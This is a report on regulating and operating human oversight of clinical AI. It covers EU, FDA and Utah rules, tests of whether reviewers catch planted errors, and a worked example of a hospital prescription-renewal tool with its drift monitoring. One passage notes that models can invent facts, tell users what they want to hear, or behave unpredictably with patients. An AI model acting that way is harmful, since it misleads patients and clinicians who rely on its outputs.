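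The definition may be too broad. A small hospital that changes a few settings might count as a controller and owe the full award for a fault in the developer's code. Read literally, the definition might also cover the state office, since it can end a company's agreement at any time, though lawmakers are unlikely to have meant that. Limiting the definition to those with real power over the part that failed would fit the draft's purpose better, but the patient would again have to find out which part failed.

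A more serious weakness is that the presumption protects a clinician who acts on a wrong output, but gives one who rejects a correct output only the general assurance that declining to use AI isn't automatically a breach. Mock jurors already treat overruling an AI flag as evidence of fault, so the draft could add to the pressure on clinicians to agree with the AI. Lawmakers could correct this by extending the presumption to clinicians who examined the patient or the scan, recorded their reasons for disagreeing, and had no clear sign that the AI was right.

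## How regulators turn oversight into testable requirements

A jury considers whether a doctor should have caught an AI's error only after a patient has been harmed. Regulators have to judge oversight earlier, usually without watching anyone work, and a doctor's signature doesn't show whether they thought for ten minutes or two seconds. The European Union, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and Utah have each written a test that could help. The EU's test is whether people are able to step in, the FDA's is whether a clinician could check the software's reasoning, and Utah's is whether a clinician actually judged the output.

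### What the AI Act requires people to be able to do

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible, and Article 26 sets out what deployers must then do. Both articles apply to AI in medical devices from August 2028.

The European Commission's text of Article 14 lists five things the people overseeing a system must be able to do. The right-hand column adds checks that are not in the Act. An inspector could carry out most of them in an afternoon on a ward.

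| What overseers must be able to do | How an inspector could check |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly | Ask the nurse in charge which patients it tends to miss, and how she would learn that it had got worse |
| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | Training records show only who attended |
| Interpret its output correctly | Show a doctor a risk score of 70 and ask what it means |
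| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Reject an output, and compare the number of steps with accepting one |
| Intervene, or stop it safely | Switch it off in a drill and see what staff do instead |

Over-reliance is the hardest of these to inspect. Article 14 requires only that overseers can remain aware of it, and a hospital might claim that a training slide achieves this. Even doctors trained to use AI scored much lower in the Lahore trial when the AI's advice contained errors. To find out whether staff resist bad advice, an inspector has to test them with deliberately incorrect advice.

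The developer might build a measure into the system, such as a button that rejects a suggestion, or specify one for the hospital to carry out, such as a weekly comparison of alerts with final diagnoses. The measures must be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. That flexibility suits a law that covers every sector, but it leaves developers and inspectors to argue about how much oversight is enough.

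Article 14 does not require a clinician to approve each output, so a hospital can comply with a person on the loop, supervising the system. The legislators could have required approval, as they did in the same article for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Deployers of those systems may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

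Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the hospital must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. It must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, and make sure any input data it controls are relevant and representative. If the hospital has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities.

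Some of these duties are easy to test. An inspector can log in as the assigned nurse and try to cancel an output, or compare the date staff first reported a problem with the date the hospital switched the system off. The duty to support the people doing the oversight is harder to test, because hospitals remain free to organise their own staff and the Act sets no limit on how many outputs one person may oversee.

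Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when AI helps to make decisions about them, but only for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. It therefore does not require them to tell patients about a tool that counts as high-risk solely because it is a medical device.

### When the FDA leaves the checking to clinicians

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check a piece of software helps decide whether the FDA regulates it at all. The guidance that the FDA (2026) issued in January explains how the agency reads the four criteria in the 2016 statute. To stay outside the definition of a medical device, software must meet all of them:

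1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

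Software that reads CT scans fails the first criterion because it analyses images. Glucose data is a less clear-cut case. A single laboratory result is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, so software that analyses the stream is a device. Software that advises patients instead of professionals fails the third criterion.

The fourth criterion concerns oversight. The FDA recommends that developers tell the clinician what the software is for, what data it needs, how they built and tested it, and what is missing or unusual in the patient's data. One of its examples is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The program was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, and its users have plenty of time to think, but it fails the criterion because the clinician can't see which facts it took from the record, whether the developer tested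 it on separate data, or which factors most influenced the recommendation.

A regulator can check all of this from the label and the screen, and the FDA notes that some developers may also need to run usability tests. But the criterion concerns what the developer intends the software to enable, so the software doesn't become a device just because the doctors at one hospital accept every suggestion without reading it.

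Under the FDA's guidance, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth criterion, because the clinician probably won't have time to examine the basis for the recommendation and because automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. The FDA used to consider urgency under the third criterion. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that moving it didn't change the agency's overall approach, and that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

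In its examples, the FDA does not plan to enforce device rules against software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, but it does plan to enforce them if the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The examples don't show how the FDA would treat a tool that predicts deterioration over the next week, so the developer has to guess.

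The guidance is more lenient towards software that gives a single answer. The FDA generally reads the third criterion as covering software that offers a professional options to consider, so software that gives a specific instruction fails it. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency "intends to exercise enforcement discretion", meaning it doesn't plan to enforce the device rules. One example is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

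This leniency has a good reason. If the FDA insisted on a list, developers could pad it with drugs that no sensible doctor would choose, making the screen harder to read. But a doctor who sees only one suggestion can simply agree, without the comparison a list would require. The developer is also the first to judge whether only one option is appropriate, and if that judgement is wrong, the doctor may never see the better drug.

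The FDA in effect treats the clinician's review as a substitute for its own. If the clinician can check the software, the agency largely doesn't regulate it. If not, the developer has to satisfy device law. The Lahore results suggest that clinician review is a poor substitute for some tools.

### Utah's definition of meaningful review

Utah's draft legislation of November 24, 2026 goes further than either of these texts, because it defines the review itself. As Nonalgorithmic quotes and summarises it, the draft divides clinical AI into three classes, according to how far a system can go on its own:

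- Assistive systems might write a note or propose a diagnosis, but any clinical action has to wait for a licensed provider's "affirmative decision".
- Directive systems follow an approved written protocol and act first, leaving the provider's review until afterwards.
- Integrated autonomous systems make diagnoses, give treatment or issue prescriptions "without meaningful review".

Directive and autonomous systems may operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, like the one that covers Doctronic's renewals.

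To count as meaningful, a review must come before the patient is affected. A licensed provider has to judge "the specific output for the specific individual" and have the power to alter or reject it. "Licensed provider" is broader than the World Medical Association's "physician", so a nurse who may prescribe a drug could presumably review an AI's suggestion of it. Five practices do not count:

- spot checks, in which the provider looks at only some of the outputs
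- review that takes place only once the patient has received the output
- making sure that the software worked, or that someone filled in every box, without judging the output itself
- a default under which the output takes effect if the clinician does nothing
- review by someone whose workload is too heavy, or whose time or information is too limited, for a proper judgement of each output

An inspector could detect most of these from a description of the workflow. By this definition, the later stages of Utah's pilots involve no meaningful review, because physicians check prescriptions only after the AI has sent them, or check only a sample. Under the draft, the state must decide whether to allow such arrangements, and a company can't describe them as physician review.

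The exclusion of overloaded reviewers is meant to prevent rubber-stamping, but it sets no numerical limit. Suppose a doctor approves 240 prescription renewals in two hours, or one every 30 seconds. That could be long enough for allergy tablets but not for a blood thinner in someone with failing kidneys. A legal minimum of two minutes per renewal would be easy to enforce, but a doctor could satisfy it by leaving the screen open. A better rule would probably require each hospital to set a limit on review speed for each tool and show evidence that its reviewers still catch errors at that speed.

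The three classes can also overlap, because an assistive system needs an "affirmative decision" while an autonomous one works without "meaningful review". The doctor who approved 240 renewals made an affirmative decision each time, but may not have meaningfully reviewed any of them. If that makes the system autonomous, a hospital could make a lawful tool unlawful by cutting staff, even if the software stayed the same. That is partly reasonable, because the review protects the patient. But the developer can't see the staffing rota, so the law would need to make the hospital responsible for noticing the change.

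The draft already gives hospitals some of this responsibility. A hospital would have to document each AI tool's version and class, the patients it covers, who may act on its output, when a clinician must review that output, who is told about failures, and who answers legal claims. The state would enforce this through the hospital's licence.

### A sepsis alert under all three tests

A hospital might use software that reads patients' records, sounds an alarm for possible sepsis, and recommends an antibiotic. Only a doctor can place the order. In a second version, the software places the order itself, and the pharmacy sends the drug unless a doctor cancels within ten minutes.

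| | EU AI Act | FDA guidance | Utah draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test | Can competent people monitor, override and stop it? | Can the doctor check its reasoning in the time available? | Does a licensed provider judge each output before it reaches the patient? |
| Sepsis alarm | High-risk, if the device needs outside assessment | Device | Assistive |
| Antibiotic suggestion | Part of the same system | Probably a device after an alarm; possibly left alone if nothing is urgent | Assistive, if the doctor has time to judge it |
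| Order that goes out unless a doctor cancels | Permitted, if overseers can intervene effectively | Device | Directive, so it needs a state agreement |
| Sepsis that the software misses | The hospital must monitor performance | The FDA can examine the miss rate in its device review | The hospital must record who hears about failures |

The FDA lists sepsis alarms among its examples of devices. On its own, the antibiotic suggestion closely resembles the example the FDA would choose not to regulate. But a doctor has to act quickly after an alarm, so the FDA probably wouldn't be as lenient in that case. If the software also analysed hourly pulse and oxygen readings, it would fail the first criterion as well.

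Utah's draft places the same alarm in its least restricted class, as long as the doctor can really judge it. Suppose a doctor covering the wards at night receives 25 alarms and needs five minutes to check each one, or about two hours in total. If 88% are false, as they were for the sepsis program that US hospitals adopted before independent testing, only three of the 25 patients have sepsis. A doctor with 60 other patients may not have two hours for these checks, and the review would then not be meaningful.

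The two American tests treat urgency differently. The FDA infers from the software's purpose that nobody will have time to check it. Utah would look at the doctor's actual workload, which is fairer to a well-staffed hospital. But the FDA can apply its test before the product goes on sale, using the developer's description, whereas Utah's test requires someone to visit the ward or study its records.

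The EU's approach is the most useful for finding missed cases, which a review of alarms cannot reveal. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to detect "unexpected performance", and Article 26 requires the hospital to monitor the system. The hospital could do this by checking each month how many patients with a final diagnosis of sepsis had triggered the alarm.

### Laws that reserve a decision for a licensed person

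Some legislators have reserved particular decisions for licensed professionals instead of defining oversight. California's SB 1120 lets health insurers use AI to review requests for care, but only a physician or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issue may refuse care as medically unnecessary. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the software must also base its determinations on specified information, and insurers must apply the software fairly.

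A law can have a similar effect without mentioning AI. Under S. 7553, which the *State AI Health Tracker* lists, a "clinical peer reviewer" must make any decision to refuse coverage. The reviewer can be a physician, or a licensed professional from the same profession and specialty as the person treating the patient.

A 2025 Illinois law prohibits using AI to make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy, but licensed therapists may use it for administrative work. A therapist must review and approve any treatment plan that AI drafts.

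California's rule covers only refusals, so software may still approve care without a doctor. This makes sense because a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money, while a wrong refusal can deprive the patient of treatment. A one-sided rule like this would be harder to write for prescribing. Renewing chlorthalidone for a woman with low potassium can injure her, but so can refusing to renew a drug that prevents a stroke.

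An inspector can confirm in minutes that a licensed person signed a refusal, but it takes much longer to find out whether that person made the decision. Someone who signs 300 refusals a day may therefore still appear to comply. Legislators could address this by adding Utah's five exclusions to laws of this kind.

### Proposals to license the software

Other proposals would give AI its own legal status. The *Clinical AI Services Act* is a draft bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a mostly conservative group that writes model laws for US states. It would create a new type of healthcare provider, the "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider", and an advisory board for autonomous clinical practice. A legislator submitted the draft, and it becomes ALEC policy only if the group's task force and board approve it.

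The Cicero Institute, a Texas think tank, argues for a similar law in its *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026). It contends that AI can win acceptance through supervised practice, as telemedicine, nurse practitioners and physician assistants did. Boards would need a supermajority to pass any rule restricting what AI may do, so that doctors couldn't use their votes to keep out a competitor.

The worry about self-interest is reasonable, but requiring a super-majority to restrict AI is risky. If a super-majority means two-thirds, a board of nine needs six votes, so four members can block a restriction even when the other five have good evidence of harm. Requiring the board to publish safety evidence for any change, whether it tightens or loosens restrictions, would address the same worry without favouring one side.

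Licensing AI could benefit patients because a board that found a dangerous fault could stop every copy of the software at once by suspending one licence. But medical licensing depends on the doctor being the same person who passed the exam, and a company may replace its model twice within a year of its being tested. A licence for AI would therefore have to apply to one version and a defined list of tasks, with the company answering for any breach, which would make it very close to product approval.

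Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that licensing clinical AI would first require common standards of competence and a central authority to oversee them. Medical exams are not an adequate test, because a model can excel at exam questions and still invent facts, tell users what they want to hear, or behave unpredictably with real patients. The State of Utah's slides for its medical board list similar gaps: no framework for an AI's competence or scope, and no standard way to report near misses.

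The American Medical Association (AMA)'s policy is that AI can't be licensed as a physician. The AMA also wants the FDA to match its oversight of generative AI products to their risk, which fits the AMA's view of AI as a tool. ALEC's new provider type would not be a physician, so the licensing policy doesn't strictly rule it out, although the AMA would presumably object.

Refusing to license AI leaves open how the law should treat software that already acts alone. In July 2026, Public Citizen asked whether such software is engaged in the unauthorised practice of medicine. If it is, and AI can't hold a licence, autonomous prescription renewals are illegal unless a state exempts them. Utah's agreement with Doctronic is such an exemption, and in practice it works much like a provisional licence, with a list of permitted drugs, a supervised period and a regulator who can end it.

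The bodies that license doctors have changed their position during this debate. The policy of their national organization, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB, 2024), focused on doctors who use AI, with recommendations on education, accountability, consent and privacy. The FSMB later set up a workgroup whose tasks included examining AI services that companies sell directly to patients. In June 2026, the FSMB still had no guidance on autonomous AI.

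In December 2026, a federation of medical boards recommended tighter oversight and accountability for AI tools that deliver medical services themselves, such as diagnosing a condition or renewing a prescription, according to Landi (2026) in *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*. The federation wants doctor-level standards for these tools, and Landi expects major consequences for developers if state boards adopt those standards.

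Boards would have to decide what "doctor-level" means. If it means making no more mistakes than an average doctor, some software might pass soon. If it also means accepting a doctor's duties, companies would have to keep proper records and answer complaints, and Doctronic's exemption from the normal rules on medical records would be hard to defend. Most boards have power over doctors, not software companies, so they might need new laws to enforce either standard.

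### Proving that someone is really checking

Critics of these rules doubt that anyone can test compliance. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the Act relies on human oversight without evidence that it works. That goes too far for medicine, since radiologists working with AI did well in the Swedish mammography trial. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires a hospital to show that its own overseers catch errors.

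Organisations asked for evidence of oversight tend to produce an organisational chart and assume that it is enough, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A chart proves that a hospital has given somebody the job, but not that the person has the time to do it or a login that allows them to cancel an order.

Better records would help. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, discusses whether a hospital could show, six months after a clinician overrides a confident AI recommendation, what the clinician saw, what confidence score the screen displayed, and which version of the model was running. For the sepsis tool, the record should also show whether the doctor opened the patient's test results before accepting the antibiotic.

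The AI Act requires hospitals to keep an AI system's automatically generated logs for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months may be enough to investigate a sepsis alarm, but a cancer missed in screening can take two years to come to light. A screening service that deleted its logs after six months would no longer have the evidence to investigate such a case.

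Even perfect records of what a reviewer did don't show whether the reviewer catches errors. A regulator could require hospitals to test this by planting errors. Airports already test screeners this way, inserting false images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. A hospital could add wrong antibiotic suggestions to the ones its doctors review. If a doctor accepted one, the software would withdraw it before the order reached the pharmacy.

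Suppose doctors reject 30 of 50 planted errors. Their catch rate is 60%, but with so few cases the true rate could be from about 46% to 73%. With 200 planted errors and the same catch rate, the range narrows to about 53% to 67%. A small hospital might need to pool its results with those of other hospitals.

The hospital also has to count how often doctors reject correct suggestions, because a doctor who rejected everything would catch every planted error. Doctors who catch 60% of errors and reject 2% of correct suggestions, for example, improve on the software only if it is wrong more than about 3% of the time. A regulator could therefore set each tool's pass mark according to its error rate.

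Planted errors take up doctors' time, and failing to withdraw one could injure a patient, so a hospital may prefer to run the test on a copy of its record system. But doctors who know they are being tested will probably look harder than usual. Invented mistakes may also be easier to spot than a model's own, so the best test material would be real errors the tool has made.

An override audit avoids the risk to patients by using decisions that doctors have already made. The simplest version, counting overrides, can be misleading. Suppose the software makes 1,000 suggestions and 50 are wrong. A doctor who overrides exactly those 50 has the same 5% override rate as one who overrides 50 at random and catches two or three of the errors.

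To tell the two doctors apart, independent clinicians have to judge a sample of the decisions that includes suggestions the doctor accepted. If 1% of the accepted suggestions were wrong, a sample of 100 would have a 63% chance of containing at least one, and a sample of 300 a 95% chance. The independent clinicians should see the patient's later test results, but judge the doctor only on what the screen showed at the time.

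Utah already tests software before it signs an agreement. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, outside reviewers with clinical and technical experience examine the proposal. The company then supplies a working version for the office's adversarial testing and, if the product includes generative AI, a list of the cases it used in its own tests. Before the pilot starts, the office could also test the physicians who will review the AI's output by giving them some of the same cases, with a few wrong answers mixed in, and counting how many they catch.

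Doctors may resist being tested with planted errors if managers can use the results against them, and the World Medical Association's statement would bar hospitals from punishing doctors over such data. A regulator could ask for results by department instead of by name. That would be enough to show whether the hospital's review works. If a whole department misses most of the planted errors, the cause is more likely to be the workload or the screen than one careless doctor.

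## How hospitals and clinicians put oversight into practice

Laws and ethical codes leave most practical decisions about oversight to the hospital. A hypothetical tool in the outpatient clinic of a mid-sized Utah hospital illustrates these decisions. When a patient asks to renew a prescription, the software reads the patient's record and drafts the renewal. A clinician approves or rejects the draft before anything goes to the pharmacy. The tool produces 120 drafts a day. All figures for this hospital are illustrative.

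### Buying and testing the tool

The hospital's medicines committee already decides which drugs to stock and can decide whether to buy the tool. For this purchase, it also needs people who understand the record system, data privacy and legal risk. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends a mixed group like this, plus a named clinical owner who is responsible for the tool. Here the owner is the clinic's lead pharmacist.

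The committee starts with the developer's evidence. FDA clearance alone is weak evidence that a tool benefits patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 cleared devices to a registered prospective trial. Because the federal model-card requirement is ending, the committee asks for the same information in the contract. According to Nonalgorithmic, Utah's draft legislation would require hospitals to obtain this information before using a tool.

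The developer's results come from other hospitals, so the lead pharmacist also tests the tool locally. The software drafts renewals for 600 past requests, and two pharmacists decide the same requests without seeing the drafts. Suppose 18 drafts contain a serious error, and 12 of those are for patients who have their blood tests elsewhere. Their results arrive as scanned letters, which the software can't read. They made 60 of the 600 requests. If the committee excludes these patients, the rate of serious errors falls from 3% to about 1.1%.

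A rule excluding some patients works only if someone builds it into the software. The AMA's *Right processes, people are critical to health AI implementation* quotes a doctor who realised that an AI's assessment of a child was wrong. Nobody had tested the tool on children, and whoever set it up had forgotten to limit it to adults. The lead pharmacist therefore checks that the software produces no draft for an excluded patient. The committee records the version it tested, the results, and the uses it allows and forbids.

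### Matching the review to the drug

The committee then decides how closely a clinician must check renewals for each group of drugs. It considers how badly a wrong renewal could hurt the patient and whether someone could correct the mistake in time.

| Drugs | Drafts a day | Harm from a wrong renewal | Chance to put it right | Review before sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hay fever tablets, skin creams | 60 | Usually minor | Good | 1.5 minutes: dose, allergies, other medicines |
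| Blood-pressure and diabetes tablets | 50 | Sometimes serious, such as low potassium | Good if a blood test reveals it early | 4 minutes: also open the latest blood tests |
| Blood thinners | 10 | Severe bleeding or a stroke | Poor | 7 minutes, by a doctor or specialist pharmacist: also look for bleeding, falls and planned surgery |
| Opioids, methotrexate | None | Can be fatal | Poor | The tool produces no draft |

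The committee records its reasons so that later members know why blood thinner renewals get seven minutes of review. Some hospitals might prefer to send renewals for hay fever tablets without review and check a few afterwards. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* accepts checks after the fact for administrative tasks but calls for stronger controls beforehand for treatment decisions. Under Utah's draft, the hospital would need a temporary agreement with the state before it could send any renewal unreviewed.

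### The tool's record

Utah's draft would also make the hospital answer six questions in writing for every AI tool it runs. For the renewal tool, the answers could look like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which version is running? | Version 4.2, installed January 11. The developer may not update it without the committee's approval. |
| Which class is it? | Assistive. Nothing goes to the pharmacy until a licensed provider approves it. |
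| Which patients is it for? | Adult clinic patients who have their blood tests at this hospital. Pregnant patients are excluded. |
| Who may act on its output, and when must a clinician review or overrule it? | Clinic doctors, nurse practitioners and authorised pharmacists review every draft before it goes out. They must reject it if a required test is overdue or abnormal. |
| Who hears about failures? | The duty pharmacist at once, the lead pharmacist and patient safety officer the same day, the developer within 24 hours, and any patient affected. |
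| Who answers legal claims? | The hospital's legal office handles them. The developer pays for software defects under the contract, and reviewers answer for errors they could reasonably have detected. |

The last answer must be backed by a signed contract. If the hospital records that the developer pays for software defects, but the developer's standard terms make the hospital pay, the record is wrong from the start. Of all the answers, the promise that someone will review every draft takes the most staff time to keep.

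### Six hours of review a day

Reviewing 120 AI-drafted renewals a day takes six hours of clinician time, at an average of three minutes each. If each renewal took five minutes without AI, the tool saves four of the ten hours a day the clinic used to spend on them. A vendor who promises to save all ten hours is leaving out the time clinicians need to read the drafts.

Suppose the managers provide only two hours a day. Clinicians could review 40 drafts properly and leave the other 80, but after a five-day week 400 patients would be waiting and some would have run out of tablets. They would more probably approve all 120 at a minute each, and the hospital would still record that a clinician reviews every draft. A minute is long enough to check the dose but often not to open the blood tests. If 1% of drafts contain a serious error, and reviewers catch 60% of these in three minutes but only 20%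 in one, the number of serious errors reaching patients doubles from 120 to 240 a year.

BMJ Future Health (2026) argues that prior review rests on "a fragile assumption" because it expects clinicians who are already short of time to oversee software as well as care for patients. Telling clinicians to be careful doesn't solve this problem, so managers have to reduce the number of drafts, pay for more time, or admit that they are using a different form of oversight.

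Reducing the number of drafts doesn't reduce the number of renewals, because patients still need their medicines. If the tool drafts only 40 renewals a day, someone has to prepare the other 80 by hand, which takes nearly seven hours. The clinic saves time only if fewer requests arrive. It could, for example, prescribe hay fever tablets for a year instead of 90 days, which would replace about four requests with one.

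The missing four hours a day would cost $150,000 a year if doctors did the work at $150 an hour, and less if pharmacists did it. At the doctors' rate, each three-minute review would cost $7.50, nearly twice the $4 that Doctronic charges patients for an entire renewal, according to Mondaq.

Checking only a sample of some renewals after they go out would also involve harder choices than managers might expect. If hay fever tablets and creams went out unreviewed and clinicians checked 10% of them afterwards, the work would still take more than four and a half hours. To cut it to two hours, the clinic would have to treat blood-pressure and diabetes tablets the same way and keep prior review only for the ten blood thinners. Most patients on chlorthalidone would then get their renewals before anyone had looked at their potassium. A hospital might defend that choice with good evidence about the tool's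 errors, but it should tell patients that it no longer reviews every renewal.

### Training staff and telling patients

The lead pharmacist decides what reviewers must learn before they get access. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use the output and act on it, while the experts focused more on technical characteristics and performance figures. Training for the renewal tool should therefore start with which test to open, when to reject a draft and whom to call. Each reviewer then works through 20 practice drafts, some of them wrong, and the lead pharmacist records which errors they caught rather than just their attendance.

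Some clinicians won't want to use the tool. Under Utah's draft, the hospital could not require them to use it as a condition of employment, so the clinic would need a way to write renewals without it. That is inconvenient, but it keeps staff in practice for days when the software is down.

When patients request a renewal, the clinic tells them that a program will draft it from their record and a clinician will check it. To help catch errors, the clinic also warns them that the program does not receive results from other hospitals, and asks about any recent tests or new medicines. If a patient doesn't want AI involved, the clinic notes this in the record and a clinician writes the renewal.

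Reviewers can approve or reject a draft with one click. The software saves the draft, the version, the test results shown on the screen, the decision and the reviewer's name. Reviewers choose a reason from a short list, such as "test overdue".

### When the tool goes wrong

One weekend, the hospital's laboratory changes its computer system. New potassium results stop reaching the renewal tool, which keeps showing the last result it received. Nine working days later, a pharmacist reviewing a draft for chlorthalidone opens the full record and finds that the patient's potassium is dangerously low. She rejects the draft, which keeps this patient safe but does not fix the fault.

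Any pharmacist on duty may pause the tool, so she stops all drafts for drugs that need blood tests and reports the fault through the hospital's ordinary incident system. Divakaran (2026), in *Clinically Aligned AI Governance*, warns that managing AI outside such systems hides its risks from the people responsible for safety. The lead pharmacist finds 540 renewals that went out after the laboratory's change. Rechecking them at two minutes each takes 18 hours and reveals three more patients with abnormal results. Doctors call them that day and explain what happened. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, proposes that plans for clinical AI include ways to investigate incidents, inform patients and offer them redress.

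The software's version never changed, so checking it would have given no warning. The laboratory should have had to get the lead pharmacist's agreement before changing a system that feeds data to the tool. Gradual changes are harder to spot. Divakaran cites a study that found clinically significant changes in a system's data within 18 months of its introduction. In another case, unmonitored drift in a model for surgical patients led to unsafe recommendations to send people home.

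Each month, the lead pharmacist checks the rejection rate and a sample of approved drafts for signs of drift. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends also checking patient groups separately, since a system can get worse for one group while remaining accurate overall. Suppose kidney patients account for 5% of renewals and their rate of serious errors rises from 1% to 10%. The overall rate would rise only from 1% to 1.45%, which the clinic could easily dismiss as chance.

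The hospital must also decide how large a change should prompt it to act. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, lists this among the open research questions. The clinic might investigate whenever the rejection rate rises or falls by half. A fall could mean that the software has improved or that reviewers have stopped reading.

Restarting the tool takes more authority than pausing it. The committee decides whether to restart it after the lead pharmacist has repeated part of the original test and recorded the result. Until the tool restarts, writing the paused renewals by hand takes the clinic five hours a day, so its shutdown plan names the people who will do this and gives priority to patients who are about to run out of medication.

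Two years later, the developer stops supporting version 4.2, and the new version fails the local test. The committee withdraws the tool, records why, and ends the software's access to patients' records. It keeps the logs for as long as patients can bring claims.

### What hospitals do now

A hospital can adopt a sound AI program and still leave its staff unsure what to do with it. Singapore General Hospital has used CARES-ML since 2023 to predict which surgical patients are likely to die within 30 days or need more than a day in intensive care. For *Adoption and Acceptability of a Machine Learning–Based Risk Assessment Algorithm (CARES-ML)*, Thai and Lum (2026) conducted 27 interviews with nurses and clinicians who had used the program. They thought it promising for ambiguous cases. Although researchers had already validated CARES-ML, the staff lacked clear instructions on what to do with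 its output, and their training was inconsistent. Unclear roles and professional hierarchy also weakened their sense that the tool was theirs to manage. The interviews covered only one hospital, so they can't show how common these problems are.

The Dutch clinicians in Mingels and Penders's study relied largely on institutions to make AI trustworthy and accountable, yet they reported limited legal and organisational support for dealing with its errors. In the renewal clinic, a pharmacist with no incident-reporting system might have rejected the one draft and done nothing more.

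Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. Yesil concludes that human oversight "vanishes" at that point. This goes too far, because researchers may not have described routine monitoring that took place. Even if the 12 were a random sample, finding none would be compatible with up to 22% of deployments having formal oversight. Still, the result is poor, given how many policies treat oversight as essential.

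Hospitals also can't oversee tools they don't know about. Clinicians and patients often use AI outside formal governance, according to a report by the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe). A doctor who pastes a renewal request into a public chatbot bypasses the committee, the record and the monitoring. Divakaran attributes some of this "shadow AI" to hospitals that offer no formal route for trying new tools, so a year-long approval process could make the problem worse.

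Approved tools can also expand beyond their approved uses. Australia's medicines and devices regulator spent a year reviewing AI scribes, which write clinical notes, and found inadequate monitoring and "scope creep" in some of them, as reported in The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026). The regulator now plans compliance action against some suppliers.

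There is some evidence that formal structures help. Divakaran reports that institutions with AI committees drawn from several professions described clearer accountability and earlier detection of risks. But these are the institutions' own accounts, and well-run hospitals are probably more likely to set up such committees.

### Guidance from the AMA and the Joint Commission

One of two voluntary sets of guidance for American hospitals is an eight-step toolkit that the AMA developed with Manatt Health, a consultancy. The toolkit covers executive accountability, governance structure, policy, vendor evaluation, oversight and readiness, and includes worksheets and sample policies, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA releases AI governance toolkit for health systems*.

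The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, published AI guidance for healthcare organizations with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations* lists its seven elements, which include governance, privacy, data security, quality monitoring and voluntary reporting of safety problems. The Joint Commission calls the guidance an "initial, high-level document". It has since launched a voluntary certification for hospitals that use AI responsibly, according to 24x7.

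The AMA's worksheets would be more useful to the lead pharmacist setting up the renewal tool. The Joint Commission's approach would be more useful to other hospitals, since a shared report about the laboratory fault could warn them before they change their own systems. Certification also brings in an outside assessor, which a toolkit can't do. Certification would reassure patients more if assessors measured how many drafts each reviewer handles and how many errors each reviewer catches.

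The AMA advises hospitals to monitor every AI tool, whatever its risk. This is a sensible minimum, because a tool that seems harmless may still cause harm. But a hospital with 50 tools should monitor the one that drafts blood thinner renewals more closely than the one that sends appointment reminders.

### Agents that take many steps

The renewal tool produces one draft for each request, and a clinician can approve or reject it. An AI agent might handle the whole request by looking for overdue tests, ordering one, writing to the patient, booking an appointment and sending the renewal. If each request involved eight actions and a clinician had to approve every action, 120 requests a day would require 960 approvals, or eight hours' work at 30 seconds each.

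A clinician who approves each action separately can also miss harm that builds up over time. Suppose a patient's potassium test is overdue. The agent orders one and renews her tablets for 30 days so she doesn't run out. She misses the test, and the agent repeats both steps the next month. Each renewal looks reasonable, but after six months she is still taking the tablets without having been tested.

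Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose classifying each task and action separately, instead of giving the whole agent one label. Their five levels could apply to renewals as follows:

- **A0, information:** the agent summarises the patient's record.
- **A1, advice:** it points out that a potassium test is overdue.
- **A2, human-confirmed execution:** it prepares a renewal, which a clinician must authorise for this patient.
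- **A3, bounded delegated action:** it orders a routine blood test without asking, within fixed limits.
- **A4, adaptive autonomous management:** it adjusts the patient's doses over several months.

The hospital would list what the agent may do, and under what conditions, in an "automation scope of practice", much as it limits what a junior doctor may do. A separate safety case would set out the evidence for each permission. If the laboratory link failed, the agent would lose permission to act on test results until someone repaired it. Liu and Liu stress that hospitals need not move up the scale, and that A1 or A2 may remain the right level.

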